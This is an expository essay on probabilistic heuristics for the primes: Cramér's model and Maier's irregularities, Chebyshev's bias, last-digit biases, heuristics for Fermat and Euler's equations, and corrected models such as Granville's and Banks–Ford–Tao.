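In 1943 Atle Selberg proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals contain close to the expected number of primes if their length divided by (log x)² grows without limit. "Almost all" means that the share of starting points up to x where the count is noticeably off tends to zero. The result covers intervals of length (log x)^λ for every λ above 2. It is compatible with Maier's theorem because it allows exceptions, and the intervals in Maier's matrix start only at multiples of P.

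These exceptions are rare as a proportion but still numerous. Granville gives a lower bound of x/e^((log x)^c) for the number of irregular starting points up to x, where c depends on λ. Since c is below 1, the bound eventually exceeds x^0.99. In Cramér's model, there are almost surely only finitely many such starting points. The model is therefore right about the typical interval but greatly underestimates the number of exceptions, which matter for any claim about every interval.

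Tables of primes could hardly have revealed the problem, because the numbers involved are very large and the deviations are small compared with random scatter. Even if a matrix uses only the 25 primes below 100, P has 37 digits, and with R = P² the numbers in the rows have about 110 digits. In the earlier example of an interval near an 87-digit number that should contain 40,000 primes, the model's typical error is 200 primes. The 0.5 percent excess that the theorem guarantees for λ = 3 would also be 200 primes, so nobody could recognise it in a single interval. The deviation stands out only at larger x, where the excess stays near 0.5 percent but the relative scatter is smaller.

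Maier's theorem doesn't contradict two other predictions. The prime tuple conjecture counts a fixed pattern over a long range, where the numbers run through every remainder many times. The prediction that the largest prime gaps grow like (log x)² also still stands, because an interval with even 11 percent fewer primes than expected contains many primes. But the theorem casts doubt on whether the constant is exactly 1, and Granville's revised model gives a larger one.

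The primes probably become regular in longer intervals. Granville thinks it is probably safe to conjecture that, for any fixed ε above 0, every interval of length x^ε contains close to the expected number of primes. The Analytic Number Theory Exponent Database still lists this as the standard prediction, with a note about Maier's deviations. The claim that the error is never much larger than the square root of the interval's length is less secure. Granville and Soundararajan showed that it fails for some intervals longer than any fixed power of log x.

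### Structure that randomness can't remove

According to *An Uncertainty Principle for Arithmetic Sequences*, a randomly chosen subset of the whole numbers almost surely has no irregularities of Maier's type. These irregularities seem to appear only when the subset is drawn from a larger set with some arithmetic structure, though very little structure is enough. The problem is therefore not quite that the primes are simply less random than Cramér assumed.

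The paper's example is the set of numbers n with no prime factor between (log n)^(1−ε) and log n. If ε is 0.01, this set contains 99 percent of all whole numbers, including the primes. The paper's results imply that any subset of it is poorly distributed, even one chosen by coin flips. A model whose random part is sound can therefore still make wrong predictions if it draws from all the whole numbers when it should have excluded some of them first.

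Cramér's model wrongly assumes that divisibility by small primes can be replaced by a constant density in every sufficiently long interval. The argument for this works only if the interval is longer than the products of the small primes involved. It sounds reasonable because the interval is much longer than any one of those primes.

### The fifty-year delay

Maier's theorem surprised number theorists. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's Probabilistic Model for Primes*, writes that for fifty years they generally believed the model gives correct answers when applied to suitable problems. They knew that it fails for local questions, such as whether two neighbouring numbers are both prime, but it seemed reliable for short intervals and for Cramér's original question about large gaps. Granville adds that the theorem contradicted what most researchers in the field believed, whether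 or not they trusted the model. He titled his survey of the subject for the International Congress of Mathematicians *Unexpected Irregularities in the Distribution of Prime Numbers* (1995). Vaughan remarked in 1990 that the primes are evidently randomly distributed, but "we don't know what 'random' means".

Selberg's theorem may have strengthened the belief, because it confirmed the prediction for almost all intervals and nobody had found an exception. But the theorem gave no reason to think there were no exceptions.

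The proof could have come much earlier. Pintz replaces Gallagher's theorem with a weaker estimate for primes in progressions that was available by 1918, when Edmund Landau showed that exceptional zeros are scarce. This estimate requires P to be much smaller compared with x, so Pintz takes z to be about (log x)^(1/N) for some N above 2, where Maier took a fixed fraction of log x. An interval of length (log x)^λ then has length z^(λN), which puts it further along Buchstab's function, where the ratio is closer to 1. The resulting deviations are smaller than Maier's but still contradict Cramér's prediction. The only other special result the proof needs is Buchstab's theorem, published in 1937, a year after Cramér's paper on the model.

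Pintz also describes how someone in the 1930s might have found the theorem by reasoning much as Granville does. Cramér's random set contains even "primes", which shows that the model should exclude multiples of small primes. To check Cramér's prediction for short intervals with the corrected model, that person would have needed to know how evenly the remaining integers are spread, which Buchstab had already worked out. They would then have had to show that the real primes are distributed like these integers. This is hopeless for one interval, but the required density is the same as the density of primes in a progression with difference P, which suggests averaging over many intervals spaced P apart.

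The simpler method also locates the irregular intervals more precisely. Maier's original argument, with some extra work, guarantees one between N and e^(c√N) for some constant c, a range that barely narrows the search. Pintz deals with an exceptional zero by removing a single well-chosen prime from P, which guarantees irregular intervals between N and 3N for every sufficiently large N.

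## Where else have the heuristics gone wrong, and what had been overlooked?

Maier's theorem disproved a prediction about short intervals. The assumption of independence has also failed in other parts of number theory, mostly for reasons that have little to do with intervals. Sometimes the overlooked fact reverses the answer, but more often it leaves the main estimate unchanged and changes which of two counts is larger or how large the errors are.

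### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat claimed to have one. A heuristic argument for the theorem takes only a few lines. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published one in 1971, and Christiano and colleagues work through a version that counts solutions one value of a at a time.

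Fix a, and let b run from 1 to a. There are a sums of the form aⁿ + bⁿ, all between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. That range holds aⁿ whole numbers, of which about (2^(1/n) − 1)·a are themselves nth powers. If being a sum of this kind has nothing to do with being an nth power, each sum is an nth power with probability (2^(1/n) − 1)·a/aⁿ. Multiplying by the number of sums gives the expected number of solutions for this a:

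(2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2)

We now add this up over all a. For squares, every a contributes about 0.41, so solutions should be plentiful, and they are (3² + 4² = 5² is the smallest). For cubes, the contribution is about 0.26/a. These terms shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so if different values of a are independent, there is a solution with probability 1. For fourth powers, the contribution is about 0.19/a², and the sum is finite and small.

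When a is small, the number of available powers has to be rounded down to a whole number. With that adjustment, Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one solution at 2.8 percent for exponent 4, 0.14 percent for exponent 5 and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents combined.

They then revise the 2.8 percent as they notice more facts. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and 2·6⁴ is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so a = 6 gives no solution. Ruling it out lowers the figure to 2.3 percent. Any solution whose numbers share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution, and excluding these multiples lowers the figure to 1.4 percent. Both the sums and the fourth powers are denser near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which makes a match likelier and raises it to 2.2 percent.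 These corrections resemble Hardy and Littlewood's. Each changes the estimate by a modest factor, up or down, without changing the conclusion. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the chance to about 0.01 percent.

For cubes, the heuristic predicts about one solution with numbers up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If the expected number is three, the chance of finding none is about 5 percent, which is suspicious but not decisive. A longer search would add evidence slowly, because each hundredfold increase in range adds only about 1.2 expected solutions.

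What settles the matter is an algebraic identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

Anyone can check this by multiplying out and replacing c³ with a³ + b³. It turns any solution into a new one whose numbers have roughly nine times as many digits. (If one of the cubes on the left is negative, moving it to the other side gives a solution in positive numbers.)

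The heuristic gave a probability of 1 because it added up infinitely many small chances, one for each a, as if they were independent. The identity shows that they are not, because a large solution may exist only because a small one does. According to Christiano and colleagues, a more careful analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. They point out that the identity is far easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that mathematicians knew it centuries earlier. Still, nobody would find it by considering only how densely the cubes are spaced, which is all the heuristic uses.

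### Euler's conjecture about fourth powers

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three fourth powers. The same kind of count predicts instead that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions. If we ignore remainders and common factors, the expected number of solutions for each d is about 0.1/d. As with cubes, the total expected number grows without limit but very slowly, and is only a little over one for d up to 400,000.

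Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988 and proved that there are infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest by computer:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Anyone who had trusted a table would have sided with Euler for more than two hundred years.

Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as the exception, and think the heuristic is typically right when it predicts a few scattered solutions. But counting can't distinguish the two cases, because the expected number of solutions grows like a logarithm in both. They differ in how the solutions are related to one another. Algebra also helped confirm the heuristic's prediction, since Elkies found his solution by studying special curves on which the equation holds.

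### Chebyshev's bias

Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4. The two kinds are equally common in the long run, in the sense that the ratio of their counts tends to 1. If a fair coin flip decided each prime's remainder, each kind would be ahead about half the time.

In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev wrote that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to be more common than those that leave remainder 1. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, report 4,808 primes with remainder 3 up to 100,000 and 4,783 with remainder 1. The primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861 and lose it at the next prime, 26,863. They do not lead again until 616,841.

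The coin-flip picture leaves out the squares of primes. A formula like Riemann's, with its sum of waves, also exists for primes with a given remainder. As in the comparison of π(x) with li(x), it counts each prime once and each square of a prime as a half. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Apart from the waves, then, the number of primes with remainder 3 balances the number with remainder 1 plus half the number of odd prime squares. The primes with remainder 3 should therefore lead by about √x/log x on average. Up to 100,000 there are 64 squares of odd primes, so the predicted lead is 32. The actual lead is 25.

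By the same reasoning, primes that leave a remainder a square can leave are usually behind primes that leave a remainder no square can. For example, primes ending in 3 or 7 are usually ahead of those ending in 1 or 9, and primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are ahead of those that leave remainder 1. In the last race, the lead does not change until 608,981,813,029, which Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found in 1976.

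The waves are about as large as the bias, so they sometimes overturn it, and Littlewood's methods show that the lead changes infinitely often. Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured in 1962 that the percentage of x at which primes with remainder 3 lead nevertheless tends to 100. Jerzy Kaczorowski and Peter Sarnak independently found that this percentage does not converge, so the conjecture is false. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Sarnak obtained a percentage that does converge by giving each x the weight 1/x, so that every doubling of the range counts equally. Measured this way, primes with remainder 3 lead 99.59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. For division by 3, primes with remainder 2 lead 99.90 percent of the time.

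Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis and that the heights of the zeros satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients, which keeps the waves from lining up too often. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) uses only the first assumption, but it counts each prime p as 1/√p, which reduces the influence of the largest primes. With this weighting, the lead of the primes with remainder 3 grows like half of log log x, and they are ahead for 100 percent of x in the ordinary sense, though possibly with rare exceptions. Arshay Sheth independently proved a more general version. The proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis reported in 2026 would make this result unconditional, but Rubinstein and Sarnak's percentages would still depend on their second assumption.

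### The last digits of consecutive primes

A much larger bias went largely unnoticed until 2016. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are equally common in the long run. If the ending of one prime doesn't affect the ending of the next, all 16 pairs of endings should be equally common too. In *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) counted the pairs among the first hundred million primes, where each should occur about 6.25 million times.

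| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

The next prime has the same last digit only 18.1 percent of the time, rather than the expected 25 percent. Chance would typically move the count for each pair of last digits by about 2,400, but the four counts for repeated digits are each more than 1.6 million too low. Chebyshev's bias is much smaller. Among the first million primes, 499,829 leave remainder 1 on division by 3 and 500,170 leave remainder 2, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent. But a prime with remainder 1 is followed by another with remainder 1 only 215,873 times, about 14 percent below the expected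 250,000.

Part of the bias has a simple cause. After a prime ending in 1, the numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 that follow could each be prime before the next number ending in 1 is reached. If numbers with the four permitted endings were independently prime, at a rate matching the average density of primes in this range, consecutive primes would share a last digit about 20.4 percent of the time. That accounts for roughly two thirds of the shortfall. But it can't be the main cause for very large numbers, because gaps shorter than 10 become too rare. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan show that the number of primes followed by such a gap is at most of order x/(log x)², and the bias they predict is larger by a factor of log log x.

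They get the rest from the Hardy–Littlewood constants. Two primes with the same last digit differ by a multiple of 10. Over a long range of multiples of 10, the constants approach their expected average, but their total falls short of what that average would give by an amount that grows like the logarithm of the range. For differences that are not multiples of 10, the discrepancy in the total stays bounded. The gaps that matter near x are of size log x, so the total shortfall is of size log log x, spread over a number of differences proportional to log x.

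Under the resulting conjecture, each repeated digit is rarer by a proportion of about (3/2)·log log x/log x, and every other pair is more common by a third as much, with further terms of size 1/log x. For the first hundred million primes, this formula gives about 4.81 million for each repeated digit, which is much closer to the actual count than 6.25 million but still too high. A longer version that skips some approximations fits better. For remainders on division by 3, it accounts for about 96 percent of the shortfall in repeats of remainder 1 up to 10¹². All 16 pairs should approach equal frequency, but so slowly that near 10¹⁰⁰ repeated digits should still be almost 4 percent too rare.

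Letting each prime depend only on the one before it would not fully correct the independent model. Under the conjecture, applying the frequencies for neighbouring primes twice does not give the right frequencies for primes two places apart.

The derivation is also heuristic. It uses the tuple conjecture for patterns that lengthen with x, and it drops the contributions from groups of three or more numbers because they should be small. Its success is still striking, because it corrects one presumption of independence with a more careful one. Anyone who looked could have seen the bias in a table of modest length. A few people did report it earlier, and Knapowski and Turán had guessed in a posthumous paper that the pairs of remainders on division by 4 are not equally probable. But every random model of the primes suggested that there was no such bias.

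### Errors that are too small

Brent's tests showed that the primes stay closer to their expected count than independent draws would, apparently because of the zeros of the zeta function. If each prime p is counted with weight log p, the expected squared error up to x in Cramér's model is about x·log x, because each number n adds a variance of log n − 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the average squared error for the real primes is only of order x.

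Pintz noticed this contradiction a few years after Maier's theorem appeared and published it in 2007. Cramér himself had proved the bound for the real primes in 1920, about fifteen years before he built the random model, and Brent remarks that it is unclear whether Cramér ever noticed the conflict. Brent also reports that the squared error for the real primes, divided by x, averages about 0.046 on a logarithmic scale when powers of primes are included, as in Riemann's formula. In the model, the corresponding figure is log x, which is about 41 at x = 10¹⁸, or about 900 times as large.

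Unlike Maier's irregular intervals, which are rare, this discrepancy is present on average over every long range. It remains even if the model rules out multiples of small primes before drawing at random. Pintz proved that no model of this general type can avoid it. Suppose a model first fixes a list of possible primes, which must include all the real ones, and then accepts each number on the list independently with probability P. The variance of the count is the expected number of primes multiplied by 1 − P. To match the real primes, the variance has to be smaller than the expected number by a factor of about log x, so 1 − P can be at most about 1/log x. Nearly every number on the list must then be a real prime, so whoever builds the model has to know almost exactly which numbers are prime beforehand.

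The number of primes in shorter intervals also varies less than in Cramér's model. For intervals of length H that start anywhere up to N, again with each prime p given weight log p, the model gives a variance of about H·log N. In *Primes in Short Intervals*, Montgomery and Soundararajan (2004) conjecture that the variance is about H·log(N/H), as long as H is somewhat larger than log N and smaller than N by a factor of at least a small power of N. If H is N^α, this is 1 − α times the variance in Cramér's model, so for intervals of length √N it is half as large. An interval of a million numbers near 10¹² contains about 36,000 primes on average. The typical deviation from that average is about 190 in Cramér's model and about 134 according to the conjecture.

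The reduction comes from correlations that are individually negligible. The variance includes a correlation for every pair of positions in the interval, which depends on the Hardy–Littlewood constant for their difference, minus 1. This quantity averages zero over all differences, but about −(log H)/H over the pairs inside an interval of length H. For an interval of a million numbers, that average is roughly −0.000014, but there are a trillion ordered pairs, and together they reduce Cramér's variance of H·log N by about H·log H. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's bias has the same source. When log H is small compared with log N, the reduction hardly matters and Cramér's variance is right.

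Montgomery and Soundararajan's conclusion has not been proved, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis. For fairly short intervals, they derive it from a strong form of the tuple conjecture in which the errors are small. For longer intervals, they also assume that those errors largely cancel. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the formula for the variance is also equivalent to a well-known conjecture about the spacing of the zeta function's zeros, and computations support that conjecture.

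The same correlations seem to explain Goldschmidt's tally of the third million. Montgomery and Soundararajan's more exact formula subtracts 1.415 from log(N/H). For blocks of a hundred numbers, it gives a variance of about 4.0 in the number of primes, compared with 6.3 for independent draws. A bell curve with variance 4.0 gives about 1,980 blocks out of 10,000 with exactly seven primes. The tally has 1,998, whereas independent draws would give 1,540. The formula is meant for much larger numbers, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

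### Two conjectures that conflict

Hardy and Littlewood's memoir also contains the conjecture that π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) for all x, y ≥ 2. In other words, no stretch of y consecutive numbers further along contains more primes than the first y numbers. This seems natural because the primes thin out, and no known table of primes contains a counterexample. In 1974 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the conjecture is incompatible with the prime tuple conjecture.

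Of the 3,159 whole numbers from −1,579 to 1,579, 498 are a prime or minus a prime. The numbers from 1 to 3,159 include only 446 primes. The centred range has more because primes are densest among small numbers, and it includes the small primes twice, once as positives and once as negatives. This suggests looking for primes on both sides of some large number N, at distances from N that are themselves prime.

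The full set of shifts is not admissible, because it covers every remainder on division by 2, 3 and other small primes. Hensley and Richards therefore discarded the smallest primes on each side and showed that the remaining shifts were admissible. For large y, the number of remaining shifts still exceeds π(y) by about 0.69·y/(log y)². The usual example has 447 shifts within a stretch of 3,159 consecutive numbers, one more than the number of primes up to 3,159.

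If the tuple conjecture is true, the 447 numbers in that pattern are all prime infinitely often, and each occurrence is a counterexample to the conjecture about crowding. Searching for one directly is hopeless, because so many primes this close together should first appear among numbers with hundreds of digits. Number theorists generally keep the tuple conjecture, which has a reason behind it, and give up the other, which rests on small cases and a general impression that primes thin out.

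The probabilistic heuristic never supported the conjecture about crowding, so this was not really a failure of the heuristic. Even Cramér's crude model contradicts the conjecture, though for a bad reason. In the model, runs of consecutive integers that are all "primes" almost surely occur infinitely often, for any fixed length of run.

### A prediction that fails for polynomials

Sawin and Shusterman proved that the Hardy–Littlewood recipe holds for twin primes among polynomials over certain finite fields, but it fails completely for some other patterns in the same kind of number system. Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross published a study of these failures in 2008. One of the simplest examples goes back to a 1962 paper by Richard Swan.

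The analogue of the Bateman–Horn conjecture for polynomials predicts how often g⁸ + u³ is prime when g is a polynomial in u with coefficients 0 or 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. For each prime polynomial, exactly one remainder of g makes g⁸ + u³ divisible by that prime, so the prime divides these values as often as it divides randomly chosen polynomials. No prime therefore divides every value, and every factor in the conjecture's correction for divisibility equals 1. If g has degree d, then g⁸ + u³ has degree 8d and should be prime with probability about 1/(8d). There are 2^d choices of g, so for degree 20 about 6,500 of the values should be prime.

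The polynomial g⁸ + u³ is not prime for any g. In this number system the derivative of an eighth power is zero, so the derivative of g⁸ + u³ is u² whatever g is. A theorem that Ludwig Stickelberger discovered and Swan developed uses the derivative to determine whether a polynomial without repeated factors has an even or an odd number of prime factors. It shows that g⁸ + u³ has an even number when u does not divide g, so it can't be prime, because a prime has exactly one. The theorem does not apply when u divides g, but then g⁸ + u³ is divisible by u³ and can't be prime either.

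The independent estimate assumes that once small primes have been accounted for, even and odd numbers of factors are equally likely. The parity barrier prevents sieves from proving this assumption. Conrad, Conrad and Gross proposed a further correction that compares how often the two occur. It equals 1 when the two are equally common and 0 in this example.

This failure occurs only when every exponent of the variable g is divisible by the characteristic of the field, as 8 is here. The example therefore does not directly cast doubt on the original Bateman–Horn conjecture for whole numbers. But it shows that a polynomial that does not factorise can pass every test with small primes and still never produce a prime.

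### What kind of fact was missing

The facts that overturned these predictions fall into four groups. Maier's theorem belongs to the group of accumulated small dependencies, because the deviations it establishes come from many combinations of small primes.

| Kind of fact | Case | Effect on the prediction | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic structure | Fermat's equation for cubes | Probability 1 becomes 0 | Argument, after a hint from the data |
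| Algebraic structure | g⁸ + u³ | A steady supply of primes becomes none | Argument |
| Secondary terms | Remainders on division by 4 | A lead of about √x/log x | Data, explained later |
| Secondary terms | Last digits of neighbouring primes | Repeats rarer by about (3/2)·log log x/log x | Data, explained by the tuple conjecture |
| Global constraint from zeta zeros | Total error up to x | Average squared error smaller by a factor of about log x | Argument |
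| Accumulated small dependencies | Spread over intervals of length N^α | Variance smaller by a factor of 1 − α | Argument |

Of the overlooked facts, only algebraic structure reversed a yes-or-no answer. The others leave the leading estimate intact but matter for finer questions, such as which of two nearly equal counts is larger or how far a count differs from its average. A heuristic can therefore be reliable for one question about a set of numbers and useless for another.

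The groups are not completely separate. Chebyshev's bias is a secondary term, but it is visible only because the zeros keep the errors small. If coin flips determined the primes' remainders, the difference between the two counts up to 100,000 would typically be about 98, and a lead of 25 would not be evidence of a bias. For larger x, coin flips would hide the bias even more thoroughly, because they produce differences of about √(x/log x), while the bias is only about √x/log x.

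Applying the usual method more carefully could have prevented only some of these mistakes. Someone who kept conditioning on small primes, as Tao's advanced heuristic recommends, could have found the bias in last digits, the smaller variance and Maier's irregularities. Further conditioning would not have led them to the cubic identity, the derivative of g⁸ + u³ or the influence of the zeta zeros on the total error.

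## Can the random models be corrected without licensing any conclusion one likes?

One can try to correct a mistake in a random model by proving a fact about the primes and then considering only random sets that share it. Christiano and colleagues warn that if this is allowed for any property of the primes, people can argue for whatever conclusion they want.

To see how, take two statements about a set of whole numbers:

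- A: the set contains no number from 1,000,001 to 1,001,000.
- B: the set contains at most one pair of neighbouring numbers up to a million.

B is true of the primes, so they also have the property "A or B", and the proof takes one line. In Cramér's model, A has a probability of about 2×10⁻³³ and B has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Because A is so much more probable, nearly all the random sets with the property "A or B" have it because of A. The "corrected" model therefore predicts, with near certainty, that there are no primes in the thousand numbers after a million, although 1,000,003 is prime.

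The same trick works if A is instead the claim that all thousand numbers are prime. Its probability in the model is about 10⁻¹¹⁴⁰, still far larger than B's. So one true fact about neighbouring numbers supports two opposite conclusions that are both false.

Someone who has proved B can block the trick by conditioning on B itself instead of the weaker "A or B", because B concerns only numbers up to a million and leaves A as improbable as before. But a rule to use the strongest facts available has no natural stopping point. Trial division also proves facts about primes, and someone who conditions on everything it proves is left with the primes themselves and no randomness. A useful model has to include some facts and leave out others.

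Even an honestly chosen correction can achieve very little. Suppose we condition only on the fact that no neighbouring numbers after 2 and 3 are both prime. This removes the false prediction about neighbours, which is one result of ignoring divisibility by 2, but the model still ignores divisibility by 2 itself, so the random set contains about as many even numbers as odd ones. In the long run, its estimate for twin primes also still lacks the factor of 1.32.

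### Granville's model

Andrew Granville's 1995 model addresses the cause. For each range from x to 2x, he sets a limit z slightly smaller than log x and discards every number with a prime factor up to z. Each remaining number n then enters the random set independently, with a probability raised above 1/log n by exactly enough to keep the overall density at 1/log n. If z were 5, for example, each remaining number near a million would be "prime" with probability 27 percent.

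As in Maier's matrix, the pattern of survivors repeats with period P, the product of the primes up to z. For the pattern to repeat many times between x and 2x, z has to stay below log x.

This model predicts longer gaps than Cramér's. Take an interval of length y, with y about (log x)², that starts just after a multiple of P. Since y is roughly z², Buchstab's function gives the number of survivors as about y/(2·log z), which is 11 percent below average. Each survivor is "prime" with probability about e^γ·log z/log x, by Mertens's theorem. The expected number of "primes" in the interval is the product of the two, (e^γ/2)·y/log x, and the chance that there are none is about

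e^(−(e^γ/2)·y/log x)

There are x/P intervals of this kind between x and 2x. Because P is smaller than any fixed power of x, this has almost the same effect as having x of them, and we should expect an empty one as long as the exponent is smaller than log x in size. That happens when y is below 2e^(−γ)·(log x)², or about 1.123·(log x)².

In Cramér's model the exponent is y/log x and the constant is 1. An interval that starts right after a multiple of P has 11 percent fewer candidates, which makes the longest gap 12 percent longer. The resulting constant, 1.123, is only a lower bound for the model, because some other stretch of the period might have even fewer candidates.

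Granville's model gives the Hardy–Littlewood constants for prime patterns in the limit, but it converges to them slowly because it ignores divisibility by primes above z. Even with z as large as log x, it would produce about half a percent too many twin primes near 10¹⁸, where Hardy and Littlewood's formula is almost exact.

### The Banks–Ford–Tao model

Banks and colleagues introduced a model in 2019 that replaces the separate draws with a random sieve. For each prime p, the ordinary sieve deletes the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by p. Their version picks one of the p possible remainders uniformly at random and deletes the numbers that leave that remainder. A number n belongs to the random set if it is not deleted for any prime up to a bound that depends on n.

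The density of the primes determines the bound, which is the only part of the model that needs adjusting. Sieving up to √n would leave too many numbers, as Hardy and Littlewood pointed out, so the model sieves up to about n^0.5615. Near a million, this means using the primes up to about 2,300 instead of 1,000. George Pólya had already suggested this cut-off to justify Hardy and Littlewood's formulas.

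The prime tuple conjecture then holds in the model without being assumed. A pattern of k shifts that leave ν(p) different remainders on division by p survives p with probability 1 − ν(p)/p, the same factor as in the singular series. These probabilities multiply exactly because the choices for different primes are independent in the model. Their product over primes up to the bound is very nearly the singular series divided by (log n)^k. Banks and colleagues prove that, almost surely, the resulting formula holds for all admissible patterns of up to √(log x) shifts within a fairly long range, with an error of about √x. Number theorists conjecture an error of the same size for the actual primes.

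The largest gap depends on the *interval sieve problem*. For each prime up to about √y, we choose a remainder and delete from y consecutive numbers all those that leave that remainder when divided by that prime. Let W(y) be the fewest numbers that can remain. Choosing remainder 0 every time leaves little more than the primes up to y, so W(y) is at most about y/log y. The best proven lower bound, about 4y·log log y/(log y)², is much smaller.

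This puzzle matters because, when y is near (log x)², the primes are smaller than log x and their product is much smaller than x. Every combination of remainders therefore occurs somewhere up to x, including the one that removes the most numbers. Only W(y) numbers are left there for the larger primes to delete, and whether they delete them all is a matter of chance. Banks and colleagues prove that the largest gap up to x in their model is almost surely close to the y for which W(y)·log y equals 1.123·(log x)², and that the same is true in Granville's model.

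Most specialists expect W(y) to be close to y/log y, which would make the largest gap about 1.123·(log x)² in both models. The proven bounds also allow this gap to be longer by a factor of about log log x/(2·log log log x). If there are infinitely many exceptional zeros, W(y) is sometimes far smaller than y/log y, and the ratio of the largest gap to (log x)² grows without limit. The generalized Riemann hypothesis would rule out these zeros, but nobody has shown that it would determine W(y).

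| | Prime patterns | Intervals of length (log x)^λ, λ above 2 | Largest gap up to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's model | Constant is always 1 | All close to the expected count | (log x)² |
| Granville's model | Right constant, relative error of about 1/log x | Irregularities like Maier's | At least 1.123·(log x)² |
| Banks–Ford–Tao model | Right constant, error of about √x for short patterns | Irregularities like Maier's | Same as Granville's model |
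| Actual primes | Right constant, by conjecture | Irregularities, by Maier's theorem | Unknown |

A strong form of the tuple conjecture also implies long gaps, without any random model. Banks and colleagues prove that if a set of numbers satisfies this form for patterns of up to about log x/log log x shifts, its largest gap up to x is at least a constant times (log x)²/log log x. This bound is only slightly smaller than the models predict, and the proof assumes a stronger version of a conjecture that has passed many numerical tests.

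### Can the tables separate the models?

Cramér's model and the two corrected models differ by at least 12 percent in their predictions for the largest gap, but long tables of primes have not yet shown which, if any, is right. So far, real gaps are shorter than either prediction. Granville and Lumley list the gaps that set a new record for length divided by (log p)², where p is the prime before the gap. This ratio is 0.63 after 113, 0.74 after 20,831,323 and 0.92 at Nyman's gap, and it could be approaching 1, 1.123 or some other number.

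Some specialists still favour Cramér's value of 1 for the constant. *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) contrasts Granville's revision with work by Marek Wolf that offers further heuristic evidence for Cramér's value.

Granville and Lumley investigated the shortfall at log x = 40, where x has 18 digits and the largest gap is 1,248. The constants 1 and 1.123 give predictions of 1,600 and 1,797. They suspected that the limiting formulas were inaccurate for such small numbers, so they had a computer count the survivors exactly for every possible starting point relative to the primes up to 19. They also used a referee's more accurate formula for the chance that no survivor is prime. These changes lowered the prediction to 1,420, still 14 percent too high. They tried every obvious variation but could not get the prediction close to 1,248.

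This calculation also shows why the tables are a poor test of Granville's larger constant, 1.123. That constant comes from unusually sparse stretches, which are too rare at this size to matter. The longest gap is most likely to occur in a stretch with 242 survivors, and the average for stretches of that length is 243. The sparsest stretches in the calculation's table have 234 survivors, but only 24 of the 9.7 million starting points produce one.

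Granville and Lumley also fitted curves of the form log x·(a·log x + b·log log x + c) to the largest gaps, once with a = 1 and once with a = 1.123. Both fit closely, but they prefer log x·(1.123·log x − 5·log log x + 6). On this curve, the largest gap does not exceed (log x)² until x has about 69 digits, while exhaustive tables stop at 20 digits. The coefficients −5 and 6 do not follow from any known argument, and one referee objected that fitting a justification to the data was inappropriate.

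Granville and Lumley mainly study the largest and smallest number of primes in any interval of length y between x and 2x. For y up to about log x, they conjecture that the maximum equals the size of the largest admissible pattern that fits into the interval, which means that somewhere between x and 2x, primes are packed together as tightly as divisibility allows. Counts for x from 10⁹ to 10¹² agree with this, even for intervals 1.5 times as long as log x, where they think the rule must eventually fail.

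For y between log x and (log x)², they conjecture that the maximum is about

log x / log((log x)²/y)

Over this range, the average number of primes grows by a factor of log x, but the maximum grows only by a factor of about log log x. Apparently nobody had noticed this before. The formula approximates the counts fairly well, but its curve bends the opposite way from the data, and Granville and Lumley cannot explain why.

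The fit is worse when y is about (log x)². At x = 10¹², such an interval covers about 763 numbers and contains 28 primes on average. The formula for this range gives a maximum of about 76, roughly 35 percent too high. Cramér's uncorrected model gives 75, so the error doesn't help us choose between the models. The minimum doesn't help either, because at these sizes every interval longer than about ¾·(log x)² already contains a prime, whereas the models put the threshold at 1 or 1.123 times (log x)².

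Counts of twin primes rule out Cramér's model. For the largest gap, however, the data don't directly support 1.123, and the preference for that value is based on the argument about small primes.

### What makes a correction legitimate

An added fact can be true and proven, as "A or B" is, and still be unacceptable because somebody chose it for its effect on one answer. Granville's model and the random sieve add only one kind of fact, the remainders that primes can leave on division by small primes, and they add it for every prime up to a limit. That choice comes before any particular question. The corrections to individual predictions then follow by calculation, and nobody can adjust them if they look wrong. Granville and Lumley's curve for the largest gap does not meet this standard, at least until someone finds an argument for its coefficients.

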